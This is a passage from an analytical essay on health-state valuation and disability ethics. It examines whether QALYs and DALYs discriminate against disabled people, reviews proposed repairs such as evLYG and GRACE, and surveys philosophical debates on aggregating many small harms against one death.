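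- **Better-informed imagination.** If the public's estimates rise once they have thought about everything that would stay the same, the focusing illusion accounts for part of the gap.

Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are they really that happy?*, tested whether people with chronic illnesses such as lung disease use the rating scale differently, and ruled this out as an explanation of their ratings. Fabian's two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, found that such shifts are widespread in general, but they are probably not enough to explain away the disability paradox.

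Lowered expectations are harder to rule out, because a contented person with modest hopes would also report good moods. Asking what risks people would take for a cure might help, but a person could refuse one because they have adapted, fear surgery or regard the disability as part of who they are.

### Is disability a harm or a difference?

Lundberg's *Disability and Health State Utility Values* sets out the *social model* of disability, in which a bodily difference becomes disabling mainly because of physical, social and structural barriers. For example, a wheelchair user has an impairment, but the steps at a library's entrance are what keep them out. Valuation surveys do not separate the effects of the impairment from those of the barriers. If a low utility for paraplegia partly reflects steps and discrimination, the sensible remedy for that part may be ramps rather than surgery.

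Lundberg argues that current survey methods are ableist, meaning they treat the nondisabled body and mind as the ideal. The surveys rely on nondisabled people to imagine disability, and respondents who live among inaccessible buildings and prejudice may conclude that disabled people can't live well. *Revisiting the Disability-Adjusted Life Year (DALY) as a Health Metric* makes similar criticisms of disability weights, citing the choice of respondents, the wording of the descriptions and the neglect of context.

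The weight for treated paraplegia rose sixfold after researchers revised a short description, which strongly supports the complaint about wording. The complaint about respondents needs refining, because patients and the public give nearly the same answers about written descriptions. Recruiting more disabled respondents for the usual surveys might therefore change the weights little, while asking them about their own lives could change the weights much more.

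The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further than the social model. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that physical disability is a "mere difference", comparable to being gay or being a woman. On her view, it can make some things in life worse and others better, and it may be a misfortune for a particular person, but it does not by itself make people worse off overall, and this would remain true in a society without prejudice or barriers. She relies heavily on what disabled people say about their own lives. She argues that dismissing their testimony as the product of lowered expectations assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.

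Pain is probably the hardest case for Barnes. Ramps and changes in attitude don't remove chronic pain or fatigue, which Albrecht and Devlieger's less satisfied respondents often reported. She can agree that pain is bad and still deny that every disability involving pain makes a life worse overall, since other things may compensate. But compensation becomes less plausible as the pain gets more severe and constant. We also can't infer much about any one disability from an average across all of them, and her view may fit deafness from birth but not a painful degenerative disease.

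Another objection is that nearly everyone wears a seat belt partly to avoid disabling injury, including many people who think that disabled lives go well. Such precautions seem odd if paraplegia is only a difference.

### Why it is still wrong to injure people

Part of the answer is *transition costs*, the losses involved in becoming disabled. A newly injured person may spend months in hospital, lose their job and have to relearn everyday tasks. Oswald and Powdthavee's figures show how large this loss can be even when a partial recovery follows. Someone who has used a wheelchair since childhood may have had no such transition, and can reasonably say both that their life is good and that they would not wish a sudden spinal injury on anyone.

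Consent matters too. Suppose kidnappers leave a woman in a distant country, and ten years later she has learned the language, married and made a life that she rates as highly as her old one. The kidnappers still wronged her, because they destroyed her plans and made a huge decision that was hers to make. A reckless driver who paralyses a pedestrian wrongs the pedestrian in the same way, even if the pedestrian is later happy. Barnes uses this kind of argument, and accepts that it also counts against removing an adult's disability against their will.

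Someone can therefore accept a duty not to injure people without believing that disabled lives are bad. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to preventing disability in general. When an infection threatens to paralyse a newborn baby, nobody is interfering with the baby's choices, and the baby has no career or habits to lose. Someone who holds Barnes's view can still cite pain, the risk of early death or the barriers the child will face as reasons to prevent the paralysis. If none of these applied, the view would give little reason to prevent it, and many people would take that as evidence against the view.

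### Whose valuations should count?

Health agencies disagree about whose values to use. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports that the British and Dutch agencies use the general public's values, while a Swedish agency prefers those of patients. The usual argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for health care, and the argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like. *Whom should we ask?* found arguments for one side or the other in 82 articles.

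The two main arguments address different questions. Taxpayers have a claim to decide how much to spend on health and who should have priority, but people who live with a condition are the better source on what it is like. They should include people with recent injuries and people who are doing badly, because a sample of long-term survivors misses the worst years and the least fortunate patients. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* distinguishes whose values researchers collect from which state those people value, their own or an imagined one. Given what Peeters found, the choice of state may matter more.

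Using patients' higher ratings has a cost that its supporters can overlook. Take the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's utility of 0.4 for a spinal cord injury, and suppose that people with the injury would put it 0.24 higher, at 0.64. The QALYs for two treatments then change in opposite directions:

| Treatment | Utility of 0.40 | Utility of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years of life with the injury | 4.0 | 6.4 |
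| A cure that replaces ten years with the injury by ten in full health | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The higher rating narrows the gap in the credit QALYs give for extending disabled and non-disabled people's lives. But it also makes a cure look less worthwhile. At £25,000 per QALY, the most an agency would pay for the cure falls from £150,000 to £90,000. The measured benefits of preventing the injury, and of any treatment that makes it easier to live with, fall in the same way.

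Patients' own ratings may also be too insensitive to guide the choice of treatment. *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status* describes a study of patients on four kinds of dialysis. Values based on the general public's preferences differed between the four groups in line with clinical impressions, but the patients' valuations of their own health did not. Patients who have adapted to a poor treatment may rate their health nearly as high as patients on a better one.

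Changing the rating from 0.40 to 0.64 lowers the implied disability weight from 0.60 to 0.36. A system that trades deaths against injuries would then count one death as much as 2.8 spinal cord injuries lasting the same number of years, up from 1.7. A designer who adopted the higher rating out of respect for disabled people would therefore build a system that accepts more disabling injuries to prevent each death.

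## Do quality-adjusted life years discriminate against disabled people, and can they be repaired?

Suppose Rosa and Omar both need a heart transplant, which would give either of them ten more years. Rosa would spend those years in full health, at a utility of 1.0, while Omar, who has long lived with paralysis, would spend them at 0.6. Saving Rosa produces 10 × 1.0 = 10 QALYs and saving Omar produces 10 × 0.6 = 6, so a program that maximises QALYs gives Rosa the heart. If hearts were plentiful but expensive, an agency willing to pay up to £25,000 per QALY would spend up to £250,000 to save Rosa and £150,000 to save Omar.

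Disabled people's own ratings might put Omar's utility higher, but Rosa comes first as long as it is below hers.

### The double jeopardy argument

In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris called this *double jeopardy* because an accident first disables someone, and the disability then lowers their priority for life-saving treatment. Like Quigley, Harris accepted QALYs for choosing one patient's treatment but not for choosing between patients. Someone may prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort for themselves without agreeing that a healthier stranger should be saved instead of them.

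Harris holds that a life is valuable mainly to the person living it, and Omar may want to go on living as much as Rosa does. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (Nielsen, 2025) quotes a related point from the philosopher Frances Kamm. If a life at 0.5 is the best someone can have, they might reasonably spend as much money and suffer as much to keep it as they would for a life at 1. They might also risk death for a chance of moving from 0.5 to 1. So even if a standard gamble correctly gives Omar's health a utility of 0.6, it doesn't show that his claim to the heart is 60% as strong as Rosa's.

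Harris's argument applies well beyond disability. He imagines six people who would each gain one year from treatment, and a seventh, George, who would gain seven years but whose treatment would cost five times as much as each of theirs. George's treatment costs less per year gained, but Harris thinks that choosing him on that basis gives no value to the other six lives. He wants a health service to save as many lives as it can, rather than as many life years, and to save lives before improving them, with rare exceptions.

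That is hard to accept as a general rule. John, Millum and Wasserman (2016) point out in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* that most people would rather cure many people of lifelong pain than prolong one life by a few days. Counting lives also requires a way to count rescues. A patient in intensive care may need a ventilator, a feeding tube and eight drugs to survive, and Harris offers no principle for deciding how many times the staff have saved that patient's life.

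One reply to Harris is that QALYs ignore a patient's earlier misfortunes. *The "Double Jeopardy" Objection to QALYs* (2014), a blog post, argues that only the gain from treatment counts. If the transplant also cured Omar's paralysis, saving him would produce 10 QALYs, the same as saving Rosa. When a treatment improves health without prolonging life, people in poor health often have the most to gain.

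Pomona College's *QALY cases* (2015) gives the figures for an example that Peter Singer and three co-authors used against Harris. Karen, who is paraplegic, and Lisa, who has a limp, each have 40 years to live and need treatments that cost the same. Karen's treatment would raise her utility from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 10 QALYs. Lisa's would raise hers from 0.95 to 1.00, a gain of 2. But if two women with the same conditions each need a heart transplant to live another 40 years, the transplant gives the paraplegic woman 20 QALYs and the woman with the limp 38.

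So the reply is right about the formula, but it doesn't help people whose disability is permanent. Omar will still be paralysed after the transplant, so a rule based only on results ranks him second.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, accept that QALYs can work against disabled people when lives are at stake, but deny that this is unfair. They use the *veil of ignorance*, a device from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position* restates their argument as a calculation of expected value. Someone with an equal chance of being Rosa or Omar can expect:

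- 0.5 × 10 = 5 QALYs if the heart goes to Rosa
- 0.5 × 6 = 3 QALYs if it goes to Omar
- 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 4 QALYs if a coin toss decides

A self-interested person who wanted as many QALYs as possible would choose the rule that saves Rosa.

In *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995), Harris replied that the veil of ignorance cannot justify the QALY rule. He also argued that the rule makes only half of the people in such a case eligible to survive, while a random choice makes all of them eligible. In *Another peep behind the veil*, McKie, Kuhse and colleagues answered that eligibility has no value in itself, because a guaranteed place in a lottery with a 50% chance of survival still gives a person only a 50% chance of survival.

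They are right about that, but John and colleagues find a more serious weakness. A person behind the veil will live one of the two lives from the beginning, not just the years after the operation. Suppose both patients are 40, the operation would give either of them 40 more years, and one has had a utility of 0.55 since birth while the other has 1.0. The possible lifetime totals are:

| Who gets the heart | Lifetime QALYs if you are the healthy person | Lifetime QALYs if you are the disabled person | Average |
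|---|---|---|---|
| The healthy person | 80 | 22 | 51 |
| The disabled person | 40 | 44 | 42 |

Saving the healthy person gives the higher average but also the worst outcome for any individual, because the person with the less healthy life then also has the shorter one. Rawls thought that people behind the veil should make the worst outcome as good as possible, which here means saving the disabled person. The argument from the veil therefore works only for someone who already accepts that a higher average can justify a worse outcome for the worse-off person.

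### Direct and indirect discrimination

A hospital that refused transplants to anyone with paralysis would discriminate *directly*, because its rule would refer to the disability. A QALY formula doesn't mention disability, but it could still discriminate *indirectly*. On the definition Nielsen uses, a policy does this if it puts a group at a disadvantage that is out of proportion to the benefits for others. Critics of QALYs therefore have to show both that people like Omar lose out and that their loss is too great for the extra health other people gain.

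Nielsen illustrates the problem with two life-prolonging treatments, each for ten patients, and a budget that covers only one of them. Patients without a disability would gain 20 years at a utility of 1, and disabled patients would gain 15 years at 0.8. One of the first treatment's patients is disabled, so it produces 9 × 20 + 15 × 0.8 = 192 QALYs. Five of the second treatment's patients are disabled, so it produces 5 × 20 + 5 × 15 × 0.8 = 160. If we counted only years, the totals would be 195 and 175. The first treatment would still rank higher, but by 20 years instead of 32 QALYs.

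Nielsen thinks it is easier to justify setting priorities by differences in lifespan than by differences in quality of life. Many people share this intuition, perhaps because counting years doesn't require anyone to judge how good another person's life is. One objection is that years matter only because of what people can do and feel in them. Lifespan can also reflect earlier injustice. *Ethical Shortcomings of QALY* (Andrade, 2024) describes a vicious circle in which discrimination shortens the lives of ethnic minorities, their shorter life expectancy lowers their priority for treatment, and the lack of treatment shortens their lives further.

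Health agencies rarely make choices like the one between Rosa and Omar. As Nielsen explains, they usually compare treatments for the same group of patients, use average utilities for that group, and offer an approved treatment to everyone who has the condition. If an agency approved heart transplants this way, Omar would be as entitled to one as Rosa. These protections come from how agencies use QALYs, so a program that calculated each patient's expected QALYs from their medical records would lack them. A program that assigned Omar a utility of 0.6 because his record listed paraplegia would come close to discriminating directly.

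### Oregon and the National Council on Disability

The first big political dispute over QALYs and disability was about Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon wanted to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments, so it paired conditions with treatments and ranked the pairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, capping teeth ranked far above removing an appendix, although untreated appendicitis can kill. The state could cap hundreds of teeth for the price of one appendix operation, and the small benefits together outweighed the large one.

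The disability objection was about treatments that save a life without restoring full health. According to *The Legality of QALY under the ADA*, from the Pioneer Institute, a think tank critical of QALYs, Oregon proposed to rank treatments by how well they returned patients to a state without symptoms. No treatment for pneumonia can do that for someone who also has a permanent disability. The state had also taken its quality-of-life values from a survey of residents, many of whom had presumably never lived with the conditions they judged. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan on anti-discrimination grounds. Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, say this rejection brought Harris's objection to national attention.

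The National Council on Disability, an independent agency that advises the president and Congress, took up the objection again in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019). It concluded that using QALYs without discriminating is very difficult and perhaps impossible, and it asked Congress to ban their use in Medicaid and in Medicare, which mainly serves older people. It drew on interviews, bioethicists' arguments, and cases of patients who could not get drugs they needed in countries that rely more on QALYs. The council acknowledged that experts disagree and that no single alternative does everything QALYs do. It preferred *multi-criteria decision analysis*, in which decision-makers score several kinds of benefit separately and then weight them.

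The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that assesses whether American drug prices are justified, replied the same day. It agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate against disabled people, but argued that discarding measures of quality of life means ignoring what patients experience. It also accused the council of treating whatever price a drug company sets as fair. ICER pointed out that high prices lead insurers to restrict access, which hurts disabled people most because they often need more care.

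The council's examples of unavailable drugs are weak evidence against QALYs in particular, because any agency with a limited budget will turn down some drugs at the price the company asks. With multi-criteria analysis, someone still has to decide how much an extra year with a disability should count. ICER has a good argument for measuring quality of life when a treatment changes it, but that argument doesn't justify counting Omar's ten years for less when the transplant leaves his paralysis as it was.

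### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, found no built-in disadvantage for disabled patients. They worked through five theoretical scenarios, then found 11 published analyses that matched them, covering rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11, the disabled subgroup gained more QALYs from treatment, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that was both cheaper and more effective than the alternative.

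Two studies of Duchenne muscular dystrophy suggest that QALYs do discriminate against disabled people. This genetic disease weakens the muscles from early childhood, takes away the ability to walk and causes early death. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) modelled an imaginary drug that delays both the disease's progression and death. At thresholds of $150,000 per QALY or more, the highest cost-effective price was 98% lower for 13-year-olds who could no longer walk than for five-year-olds who could, although the drug delayed the disease equally in both groups. At thresholds of $100,000 per QALY or less, the drug was not cost-effective for the older group even if it was free and stopped the disease permanently.

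Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, separated the effects of delaying progression and delaying death. They compared three imaginary drugs, each with a ten-year delay, using utilities of 0.73 for young children who can walk, 0.21 for the stage just after they lose that ability and 0.18 for the last stage. These are the results for five-year-olds at $100,000 per QALY, with future years and costs discounted by 3% a year:

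| What the drug delays | Years of life | QALYs gained | Change in other care costs | Highest cost-effective annual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression and death | 20.15 | 4.62 | +$81,317 | $18,911 |
| Progression only | 15.27 | 3.38 | −$109,694 | $29,338 |
| Death only | 20.15 | 0.88 | +$218,901 | −$6,506 |

The drug that delays only death adds almost five years of life after discounting, but at a utility of 0.18 those years amount to 0.88 QALYs. At $100,000 per QALY, they are worth $88,000, while keeping the patient alive costs an extra $218,901. The drug would be cost-effective only at a negative price, meaning the manufacturer would have to pay the health system to use it. At a utility of 1, the same years would be worth about $488,000, and the drug would be cost-effective at a positive price. The negative price results from the low utility and the high cost of care together, so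 changing how we count health would address only the low utility.

Comparing the first two drugs by annual price makes longer survival look less valuable than it is, because patients who live longer also take the drug for longer, which spreads its value over more years. Multiplying each annual price by the years of life gives a total value of about $381,000 for the drug that delays both progression and death, and $448,000 for the one that delays only progression. Even in total, then, the drug that also prolongs life is worth less at this threshold. At $200,000 per QALY, its annual price is still lower, but its total value is higher, at about $843,000 against $786,000.

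Some of the researchers work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for Duchenne and would benefit from a measure that supported higher prices. But the utilities and care costs come from a model ICER had published, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The result depends heavily on the utility of 0.21 for children who can no longer walk, although Sedita and colleagues note that these children can generally still feed themselves, use a computer and go to school.

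The Duchenne results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, because QALYs treat relieving a disability differently from prolonging a life with one. If a treatment raised Omar's utility from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, he would gain 2 QALYs, while Rosa would gain none because her utility is already 1.0. If a treatment instead saved each of their lives for ten years, Omar would gain 6 QALYs and Rosa 10. Patients with arthritis, diabetes or kidney disease can often gain from treatment that improves their health, whereas the Duchenne drug that delays only death just prolongs life with the disability. The finding that disabled patients did well in 9 of 11 analyses is therefore weak evidence about who would get a heart or a ventilator.

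The disadvantage is greatest for health states with a negative utility, where added years count as a loss. Schneider (2021) objects in *The QALY is ableist* that patients in these states usually think their lives are well worth living.

### What the public thinks of the reasons

Philosophers often treat some reasons for giving a disabled patient lower priority as better than others. For example, a disability that makes an operation less likely to work seems more relevant than one that makes the patient less productive. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen, 2025) tested whether the public agrees by asking 1,100 British adults about Adam and Bob, who equally need cataract surgery. Bob also has arthritis, and the hospital decides to treat only Adam on grounds of cost-effectiveness.

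Some participants read only this story. Others also read one of five justifications: that patients with arthritis live shorter lives, that they have a lower quality of life, that they are less economically productive, that the surgery is less effective for them, or that it is more expensive for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of how wrong the decision was ranged from 5.52 when the reason was cost to 5.81 when the hospital gave no particular reason. The differences were not statistically significant. The ratings for lifespan (5.55) and quality of life (5.74) were too close to support Nielsen's view that people see an important difference between them.

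The experiment may have made the justifications look weaker than they are. Every version of the story already mentioned that arthritis reduces life expectancy, quality of life and employability, and the ratings were so high that there was little room for differences. The story is also an odd test of QALYs, because an ordinary calculation counts only the improvement from surgery. Arthritis would lower Bob's score only if it shortened his life or reduced the benefit of seeing better. The study is good evidence that people object to denying a disabled person a routine operation, but it doesn't show how they would choose between Rosa and Omar, where saving one means the other dies.

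### Why repairing the QALY is hard

Now add a third patient. Lena is paralysed like Omar, but her treatment would cure her paralysis as well as save her life, so she would have ten years in full health. Many people would agree with all of these judgements:

- Saving Omar is as valuable as saving Rosa.
- Saving Lena and curing her is better than saving Omar, who stays paralysed.
- Saving Lena is as valuable as saving Rosa, because both would then have ten healthy years.

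But these judgements can't all be true. If Omar's rescue is worth as much as Rosa's, and Rosa's as much as Lena's, then Lena's can't be worth more than Omar's. John and colleagues call this problem the *QALY trap*, after a remark by the physician Peter Ubel and his co-authors. The problem affects any method that gives each outcome a single score, so every proposed repair means giving up at least one of the judgements.

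The table shows how the three patients score under each of the four repairs to the QALY. The last column shows the score for curing the paralysis of someone who would live another ten years anyway.

| Measure | Rosa | Omar | Lena | Cure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALY | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| evLYG | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Health years in total | 10 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| QALY × 1.67 for disabled patients | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
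| GRACE (simplified) | 10 | 7.7 | 10 | 2.3 |

**Equal value of life years gained (evLYG).** This measure gives every added year the same utility, whatever the patient's health. Sedita and colleagues use 0.851, the average for the general population:

evLYG = QALYs gained in the years the patient would have lived anyway + 0.851 × added years

Rosa and Omar now score the same. In the Duchenne model, the annual price of the drug that delays both progression and death rises from $18,911 to $33,359, which is higher than the price of the drug that delays only progression. The price of the drug that delays only death rises to $9,739, but with a threshold of $50,000 per QALY its price is still below zero because of the cost of care.

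However, evLYG gives the same score to ten added years with paralysis and ten without. Suppose surgeons could save Rosa with either of two operations, one of which would leave her paralysed. A program that maximised evLYG would rate them equally, and would choose the paralysing operation if it was slightly cheaper. The National Council on Disability describes evLYG as a supplement to the QALY, but when the two measures favour different options, someone still has to decide which to follow.

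**Health years in total.** The health economists Basu, Carlson and Veenstra proposed this measure in 2020. It scores length and quality of life separately and adds the results:

health years gained = added years + change in utility × years lived with treatment

The change in utility is the difference between the patient's health with the treatment and what it would have been if they had lived as long without it. Omar's utility doesn't change, so he scores 10 + 0 × 10 = 10, the same as Rosa. Lena scores 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14, so her score includes the benefit of the cure, which evLYG leaves out. But saving Lena now counts for more than saving Rosa, although both would have ten healthy years. If only one of them could have the heart, it would go to Lena because Rosa had never been paralysed.

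Both evLYG and health years in total also give full credit for years in states with negative utility. For patients who want to go on living, this corrects the fault that Schneider describes, but it also rewards treatments for prolonging lives that patients consider worse than death. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, also object that neither measure has a well-developed basis in economic theory.

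**Severity and equity weights.** Another option is to keep the QALY and multiply it by a weight for patients with a stronger claim:

weighted gain = weight × QALYs gained

The result depends on which measure of severity determines the extra weight. Mahdiani, Münch and Paul (2024), in *A QALY is [still] a QALY is [still] a QALY?*, assess *proportional shortfall*, which is the share of a patient's remaining healthy life that the illness would take away. Without a donor heart, Rosa would lose 10 QALYs out of 10 and Omar 6 out of 6. Both lose 100%, so they get the same weight and Rosa stays ahead. Weighting by the number of QALYs each patient would lose, relative to their own prospects, would be worse for Omar, because Rosa has more to lose. As *It’s hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* observes, a severity score based on QALYs also reflects the opinions of members of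 the public who don't have the condition.

John and colleagues prefer a moderate form of *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. This would give Omar extra weight for the disadvantages he has already had. He needs a weight of 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67, to equal Rosa's score. Lena then scores 16.7, which a prioritarian can defend by pointing out that her life has gone worse than Rosa's so far. Setting the weight is harder. A smaller weight would leave Omar's score below Rosa's, and one chosen to make them equal would have to change whenever researchers revised the utility of paralysis. At a utility of 0.8, for example, it would be 1.25.

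**Generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE).** An ordinary QALY calculation counts an improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 the same as one from 0.8 to 1.0. GRACE, which Lakdawalla helped to develop, assumes that extra health matters more to people who have less of it. In simplified form:

gain = years × (*W*(utility with treatment) − *W*(utility without treatment))

Here *W* is a curve that is steep at low levels of health and flatter at high ones, and being dead counts as 0. If *W* is the square root, for example, an improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth about 0.19 per year, and one from 0.8 to 1.0 is worth about 0.11. This favours treatments for people in poor health. Omar's score also rises, from 6 to 7.7, because the square root of 0.6 is about 0.77.

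But he still comes second, and the value of curing paralysis falls from 4 to 2.3. For these patients, the curve has the same effect as raising the utility of paralysis from 0.6 to 0.77. The full method makes further adjustments, including one for permanent disability, and its results depend on estimates of how people feel about risks to their health.

### Using separate rules for separate decisions

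The trap comes from using one score for every decision. Ubel and colleagues suggested valuing life-saving treatment equally for nearly everyone, and separately valuing treatments that relieve a disability. John and colleagues object that a health service would then pay more for two treatments, one that saves a patient's life and one that cures their disability, than for a single treatment that does both, even though the patient would benefit equally.

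This objection matters for an agency that sets prices for all kinds of treatment, but much less for a program that only ranks patients for heart transplants, because the program never has to price a cure. It can give Rosa, Omar and Lena equal priority, and their doctors can still choose the operation that leaves each of them in the best health.

Beckstead and Ord argue that separating the decisions in this way leads to strange results. Suppose Alice and Beth will both die without treatment, and there is only enough for one of them. Alice could live for 45 years but would be blind. Beth could live for either 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight, and she strongly prefers the 35 years. Under a rule that selects the patient who could gain the most years and then lets her choose her own treatment, Beth is selected because she could gain 60 years, and she chooses the 35. But if the vial for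 the 60-year treatment breaks, Alice could now gain the most years, so the doctor must treat her instead, even though nobody was going to use the broken vial.

Ranking by QALYs avoids this, and Beckstead and Ord think that its treatment of disabled patients may be the lesser evil. They also show that replacing the rule with a lottery does not remove the problem, because the odds can depend in the same way on a treatment that nobody will use. But they concede that the inconsistency is unlikely to cause trouble in practice. A program that ranks patients by QALYs, by contrast, would put Omar behind Rosa every time.

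## Can many injuries outweigh one death?

A program that uses QALYs, DALYs or any of the proposed repairs adds up everyone's losses, so enough small losses outweigh any large one. Philosophers call this *aggregation*.

Suppose a 20-year-old will die without treatment but would otherwise live in good health to 80. The death counts as 60 DALYs. A mild lifelong condition with a weight of 0.005 counts as 0.005 × 60 = 0.3 DALYs in someone of the same age, so 200 cases equal one death. Given a choice between saving the 20-year-old and curing 201 people, a program that minimises DALYs would cure the 201. If the condition lasted only a day, about 4.4 million cases would equal the death, and the program would still choose to cure any larger number.

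Giving extra weight to people in the worst health raises the number of mild cases needed to equal a death, but enough mild cases still equal it. *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2022) describes a Norwegian proposal that counts a QALY three times as much for someone with a large health burden as for someone with a small one. With that weighting, 600 cases of the mild condition would equal the death.

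### Do the numbers count at all?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects aggregation even when the harms are equal. A rescuer has a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Taurek disputes the common view that five deaths are worse than one by asking who they are worse for. David's death is worse for David, and none of the five loses any more because four others die too. Since nobody suffers a loss five times as large as David's, Taurek would flip a coin to give all six people an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

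On this view, 200 people who each lose 0.3 years of healthy life don't add up to anyone losing 60 years. But Taurek doesn't conclude that we must save the life. He thinks a rescuer may even save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. He argues that if the arm's owner could permissibly choose to keep it, someone else may make that choice for them.

Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) begins by questioning that step. The obvious difference between the two choosers is whose arm it is. People may be allowed to favour their own bodies and their friends, but a hospital's software has no body or friends, so that permission doesn't apply to it.

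Frances Kamm argues that the number of deaths matters. It is worse if B and C both die than if only B dies, because it is worse for C and better for nobody. B's death alone is as bad as A's death alone. So it is worse if B and C die than if only A does. Taurek can deny that A's death can be substituted for B's in this way, but he then has to accept tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or fifty. Most ethicists find that unacceptable.

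### From headaches to deaths

Counting equal harms doesn't settle whether many small harms can be worse than one large harm. Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that they can. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The same reasoning continues through more serious injuries up to mutilations, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, so that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough mild headaches are worse than one death.

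Anyone who denies that enough minor injuries can outweigh one death has two options. They can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Or they can hold that, at some point on the scale from minor injury to death, no number of one harm could outweigh a single slightly greater harm. The most likely point is between death and the harm just below it. But then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible.

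Norcross's own position is also hard to accept. He imagines Fred, who is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for an outbreak of hour-long headaches. Fred passes a drowning baby and will miss the train if he stops to rescue it. His view implies that Fred may let the baby drown if there are enough headaches to cure.

### Adding only the harms that are close enough

T. M. Scanlon proposed a position between Taurek's and Norcross's. In a passage quoted in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), Scanlon holds that numbers matter only when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Otherwise, we should always prevent the greater harm. Under Kamm's similar Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, if we can either save one person's life or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat shouldn't break the tie.

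Kamm also holds that in at least some decisions, even paraplegia is not close enough to death to be relevant, so no number of cases could outweigh one life.

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Alex Voorhoeve (2014) turns the idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose health is at stake has a claim to be helped. The claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. We then add up the claims that count, weighted by strength, and choose the option with the largest total.

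Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a weaker claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one. It counts if the person who has it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could permissibly choose to help themselves rather than the stranger with the most at stake.

Suppose a health service can do only one of three things: save one young adult's life, prevent 1,000 cases of paraplegia, or prevent a billion broken fingers. The young adult has the strongest claim. Someone facing paraplegia could permissibly use their own medicine on themselves instead of giving it to a dying stranger, so the paraplegia claims count against the claim to life. It would be wrong to protect one's own finger from breaking while a stranger died, so none of the billion finger claims count. Voorhoeve assumes that 1,000 cases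 of paraplegia are enough to outweigh one life, so the service should prevent the paraplegia.

With a disability weight of 0.3 for paraplegia, a program that minimised DALYs would instead prevent the broken fingers if each break took away more than about nine and a half minutes of healthy life.

### Where to draw the line

A Dutch advisory council proposed a cut-off of this kind in 2006. Voorhoeve (2020), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, explains that conditions with a weight below 0.1 would get no public money. For other conditions, the state would pay up to €80,000 multiplied by the weight for each DALY prevented. The weight therefore counts twice, once in the number of DALYs and once in the price per DALY.

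Saving the 20-year-old averts 60 DALYs at €80,000 each, which justifies spending €4.8 million. Preventing one case of paraplegia averts 0.3 × 60 = 18 DALYs at €24,000 each, which justifies €432,000. It therefore takes 12 cases to outweigh the death, compared with four if we simply add DALYs.

| Lifelong condition | Weight | Cases equal to one death, adding DALYs | Cases equal to one death, Dutch proposal |
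|---|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia | 0.30 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| Erectile dysfunction | 0.10 | 10 | 100 |
| Mild condition | 0.005 | 200 | No number is enough |

The Dutch government first rejected the proposal, but a later coalition endorsed it in outline in 2012.

The cut-off creates a sudden jump, because 100 cases of a condition weighted 0.10 equal one death, but no number of cases weighted 0.09 does. Voorhoeve thinks a cut-off of 0.1 is too high. A 20-year-old with a condition weighted 0.09 loses 5.4 years of healthy life, and nobody is obliged to give up five years of their own life to save a stranger, so by his test the 20-year-old's claim should count.

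Voorhoeve prefers a threshold based on the loss over a whole life, and tentatively suggests 0.33 DALYs or less, which is about four months of good health. At 0.33, the mild condition falls just short of the threshold, because each patient loses 0.3 DALYs over 60 years. If the patients lived to 90 instead of 80, each would lose 0.35 DALYs and their claims would count. He accepts that the boundary is vague, but a program that applied the rule would need an exact figure.

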